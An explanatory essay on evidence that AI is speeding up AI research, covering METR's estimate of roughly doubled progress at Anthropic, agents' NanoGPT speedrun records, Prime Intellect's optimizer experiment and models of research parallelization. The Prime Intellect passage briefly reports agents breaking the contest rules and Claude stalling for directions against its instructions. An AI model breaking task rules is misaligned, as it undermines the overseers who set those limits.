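The best evidence on whether progress sped up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). About two and a half full-time-equivalent METR staff examined internal data and held about 15 interviews between 12 August and 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free AI use for the work.

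METR measured progress by comparing the growth in scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index since October 2025 with the growth before then.

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| All developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |

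METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. With the main estimate of 1.9, that implies a speedup of about 1.7 from AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but this doesn't rule out faster growth in compute for experiments. METR also thought that causes other than AI probably contributed to the faster progress of late 2025.

The result is higher than Anthropic's public estimate from August, which said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company considered a higher figure plausible. By METR's calculation, one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was defensible, but a reader could easily have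 taken it to mean progress was nowhere near doubling.

Some of the apparent acceleration may come from the index. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's caveats that the index covers tasks with answers that are easy to check and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. To explain the lower estimate for all developers, METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the recent rise look too steep, or that the company tunes its models less to benchmarks than others do. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index differs from Epoch AI's because it probably contains more coding and agent tasks, while progress in mathematics has more influence on Epoch AI's.

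Acceleration from new training methods could also be mistaken for the effect of additional researchers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. But OpenAI introduced the first reasoning model in 2024, within METR's comparison period, so the introduction of these models alone doesn't easily explain a further acceleration after October 2025.

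Outsiders can't check most of this. METR writes that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, who defended the redactions. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Some of the scores also come from models that Anthropic had not released. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at the public models could still see a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

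### Agents in the speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun has public code and a fixed target, so outsiders can see what agents contributed. By April 2026, its official history credited four records jointly to an AI agent and a person.

| Agent | Record | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Hiverge | 32 | division of training among chips, control of skip connections |
| Locus | 60 | a single GPU program for several steps of the loss calculation |
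| Aster | 69 | more efficient use of the chips' memory |
| Station | 72 | a higher minimum learning rate, short sequences early in training |

METR rated all four records as shallow or moderate, and none of the ideas originated in the contest. This is weak evidence that agents lack originality, because most human records are similar. About a third of the later records were inventions, so four records drawn at random would include no inventions about 20% of the time. Station also found the setting that the compiled program had ignored for months. METR doesn't know how closely people directed these agents, how many attempts failed or how much compute the agents used.

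Prime Intellect's experiment on the optimizer track shows the failures more clearly because the company published its logs. For two weeks, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex proposed changes, ran them on idle chips and recorded the results. They set records by tuning and combining known methods.

The agents often judged experiments badly. They sometimes tested a new optimizer without first tuning its learning rate, then dropped it after a poor result. Prime Intellect suspects the agents lost some good ideas this way, possibly including the Shampoo optimizer. Researchers make the opposite mistake when they tune their own method more than the baseline. The agents also kept adding components and rarely removed any. When Claude did one thorough round of removing components and retuning, it saved about 20 steps, a third of the 60 steps by which it finally beat the human record.

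The agents also had problems working alone. Claude stopped to ask for directions although its instructions told it to continue, and it spent about 22 hours of its first run idle. Neither agent reliably checked for new public proposals. Claude found Contra-Muon, which became an important part of its best script, only after people restarted Claude. About 74 hours passed between Codex's first test of NorMuon and its first test of a closely related method. People intervened around 100 times, mostly to check progress but also when an agent broke the rules or concentrated too long on one method. Prime Intellect calls the experiment a lower bound on what agents can do, and a few of these faults, such as not checking for new proposals, look easy to fix.

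METR measured when hiring a person becomes cheaper than using an AI agent. From interviews with two leading contributors, it estimated that a further 1% speedup took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. It then gave agents an existing record script and continuous access to four machines. An agent's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which its improvement equals what people would achieve. Below that budget, the agent is the better investment.

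The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,000. At $2,500 per percentage point, even the highest corresponds to a speedup of just over 1%. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the runs. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made significant improvements, though METR thinks the contest's maintainer would accept only about 70% of their changes.

Running an agent twice doesn't double the gain, even when the agent beats a person at $1,000. METR compares research to picking apples. An agent that can only reach the low branches picks those apples quickly and leaves few for another run, while people are slower but can reach higher. The test only covers agents working alone, and a person who used an agent for the easy improvements might do better than either alone. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project, in which agents look for improvements to his small language model program nanochat,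 also produced speedups, but METR mentions it only as an anecdote.

### Research without a score

An agent working on the speedrun can see after a few minutes whether a change helped, but many parts of AI research have no such score, and the evidence on them is mixed. Among the studies that Cunningham and colleagues review, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2025) found that AI-generated research ideas got high ratings compared with people's. Trehan and Chopra (2026) examined four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses in both judgement and execution. METR also cites a survey that Anthropic published with its Claude Mythos Preview model, in which only 4 of 18 respondents thought that, with three months of improvements to the software around it, the model could replace an entry-level researcher.

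Ratings of ideas are weak evidence, because an idea that reads well can still fail in an experiment. In Prime Intellect's test, none of the ideas the agents came up with on their own worked.

### How many researchers can work at once

Better agents would still get in each other's way if a laboratory couldn't divide the work. The formula for research effort that Whitfill and Wu use, described earlier, represents duplicated work with a constant penalty, λ, so duplication never puts a ceiling on the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as much research effort makes progress ten times as fast, and 10,000 times as much makes it a hundred times as fast.

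Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this can't continue indefinitely. However many engineers join a factory, they won't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements, usually in several rounds. He proposes a different rule:

effective research input = min(raw input, capacity for parallel work)

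Raw input includes researchers, agents and chips. The capacity for parallel work consists of the tools and methods for dividing research, carrying it out, coordinating it and recombining the results. If a laboratory can coordinate at most 1,000 researchers, growing from 500 to 1,000 doubles its effective input, but growing from 1,000 to 100,000 adds nothing until it finds better ways to divide the work.

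Trammell uses this rule to ask what happens once AI does all AI research. In the usual models, better algorithms let the same chips run more automated researchers, who find still better algorithms. If the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the research input behind it, these models predict that progress will keep accelerating. With a limit on parallel work, the prediction also depends on how fast that limit rises:

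| Growth of the capacity for parallel work | Progress after automation |
|---|---|
| at least as fast as effective research input | accelerates as the usual models predict |
| slower than research input, but faster than the technology itself | keeps accelerating, but more slowly |
| just enough for ordinary exponential growth | may grow at a faster rate, but doesn't keep accelerating |

More chips can shorten a research project only so far, because some of the work must be done in sequence. Within each experiment, later calculations depend on earlier ones, so only technical advances such as faster chips can shorten it. Experiments can also depend on one another. If a project needs ten experiments that each take a day, and each is designed from the result of the one before, the project will take ten days however many chips the laboratory has, although the chips could run many such projects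 at the same time.

Researchers also have to coordinate, which means avoiding duplicate plans, learning from each other's results, spreading out over promising directions and combining what they find. Agents have some advantages here because new copies can start with everything the others know, and they can exchange code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time increase in how many can work together. But copies of one model share its biases, and he suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

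Trammell believes that a lack of research input has usually been the more important limit so far, so his model gives little support to the claim that coordination already holds back work on architectures. But in his model, coordination could become the limit if agents multiply faster than methods for using them develop.

He suggests testing this by giving larger and larger groups of agents a well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT training more efficient, for a fixed period. Researchers could then see at what number additional agents mostly duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools raise that number. The test would have to separate the effect of crowding from the growing difficulty of finding improvements as the program gets better. Researchers could do this by comparing 100 agents working for one day with one agent working for 100 days, starting from the same script and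 using the same total chip time. If the single agent got further, the difference would measure how much progress was lost by working in parallel. Because speedrun runs take only a minute or two, the test would show much more about coordination than about the delays of large training runs.

### Whether the speedup can sustain itself

METR's doubling happened while Anthropic's supply of chips and staff was growing. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress could keep accelerating without such growth, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Better models would have to speed up research enough to make up for improvements getting harder to find. Their condition, in simplified form, is

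r × e × 6.5 > 1

The return to research, r, compares how fast algorithms improve with how fast research effort grows. The figure 6.5 converts improvements in algorithms into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of model capability. Ten times as much compute raises a model's score by about 15 points, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms ten times as efficient would raise it by the same amount. The unknown, e, is how much more research effort a laboratory gets from a model that scores one point higher.

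They set r at 1 because estimates suggest that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both roughly triple each year. The condition then holds if e is above 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research more than about 15% more productive.

The comparison figure of 9% has a weaker basis. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not shown a clear benefit from AI in engineering. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold increase in productivity from Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold increase over 16 points works out to 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues consider fourfold very likely too high. They add that research speeds up less than people's work does, since labour is only one input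 to research.

The threshold is just as uncertain. Other estimates of algorithmic progress that they cite change r, and with it the required gain, if research effort still grows threefold a year:

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Return to research (r) | Required gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times, small models | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5 times, largest models | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times, the value they use | 1.00 | 15% |
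| 3.5 times, with all stages of training | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times, with all stages of training | 2.10 | 7% |

On the highest estimate, 9% would already be enough. But research effort has probably grown faster than threefold since laboratories began using agents heavily, which would lower r and raise the requirement again.

The newer reports from Anthropic's staff don't settle whether productivity has risen by 15% per point. At that rate, productivity would multiply by about 9 over 16 points, and staff reported a 12-fold increase in October. But they were using an internal model that probably scores well above Opus 4.8. If it scores 22 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the increase would have to be about 22-fold. The recent doubling in reported productivity between Mythos 5 and the newest model is more striking, because it would exceed 15% per point if the two models are less than five points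 apart. All of this depends on self-reports, which proved unreliable in METR's experiments.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from efficiency, meaning how much of that work each chip can do. Acceleration becomes self-sustaining only if both improve fast enough, which happened in 49% of the paper's simulations. The growth of efficiency was the largest source of uncertainty, and no self-sustaining acceleration occurred in the fifth of simulations where efficiency grew most slowly. The model doesn't include compute for experiments, so a shortage of chips could prevent an acceleration that it predicts.

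### Why progress hasn't risen in step with labour

A doubling of progress is a lot for an industry that was already moving fast, but it is far smaller than the twelvefold increase in reported productivity. Exaggeration probably explains some of the difference, and there are several possible reasons for the rest.

A shortage of research compute is one obstacle. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" and expects it to matter more as other obstacles shrink. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing allocated to models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the released capacity. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting, though a company that has already paid for its chips will use them even for experiments of modest value. In METR's NanoGPT test, experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most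 runs, but METR attributed this partly to an inefficient setup.

However, a modest speedup doesn't prove that chips are the limit. If an agent-workday were worth as much as a human one, OpenAI's research labour would have grown 4.1-fold. With compute unchanged and equal weights, the CES formula gives 1.9 times the research effort at a σ of 0.83 and 2.3 times at a σ of 2.58. So research effort would roughly double whether or not there is a hard ceiling. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic, but the company redacted its analysis of them.

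Weak judgement would have a similar effect. Agents that run many badly chosen experiments add hours but little progress, as they often did in Prime Intellect's test. McCandlish summarises METR's findings as showing that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Agents' judgement may be improving, though. Anthropic compared its staff's research decisions with those of its Claude models. Mythos Preview's decisions were better 64% of the time in April 2026, while the 2025 models had only matched people. Anthropic developed both the test and the model, so an independent replication would be stronger evidence.

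Poor coordination would show up as queues and duplicated work. Anthropic, for example, developed a backlog in code review because agents produced code faster than people could check and combine it. But review also takes skill, so the backlog could mean that the company has too few good engineers. A different queue shrank at OpenAI, where fewer researchers asked other teams for technical help and one team stopped holding office hours because agents now solve many such problems. Neither company has published how often its agents repeat each other's experiments, which would be the most direct evidence.

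It may also be too early to see the full effect. Agents began working more hours than people at OpenAI only in June 2026, and any improvement they found that month has to pass further tests and go into a large training run before it can raise a benchmark score. Published estimates for Anthropic have risen quickly, from at least 1.5 in the documentation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September to about 1.9 in METR's report in November, though the later estimate includes additional internal models. If delay is the main reason, progress should keep speeding up for several months even at a laboratory that stops adding agents, which would not happen if the cause were a shortage of chips, judgement or coordination.
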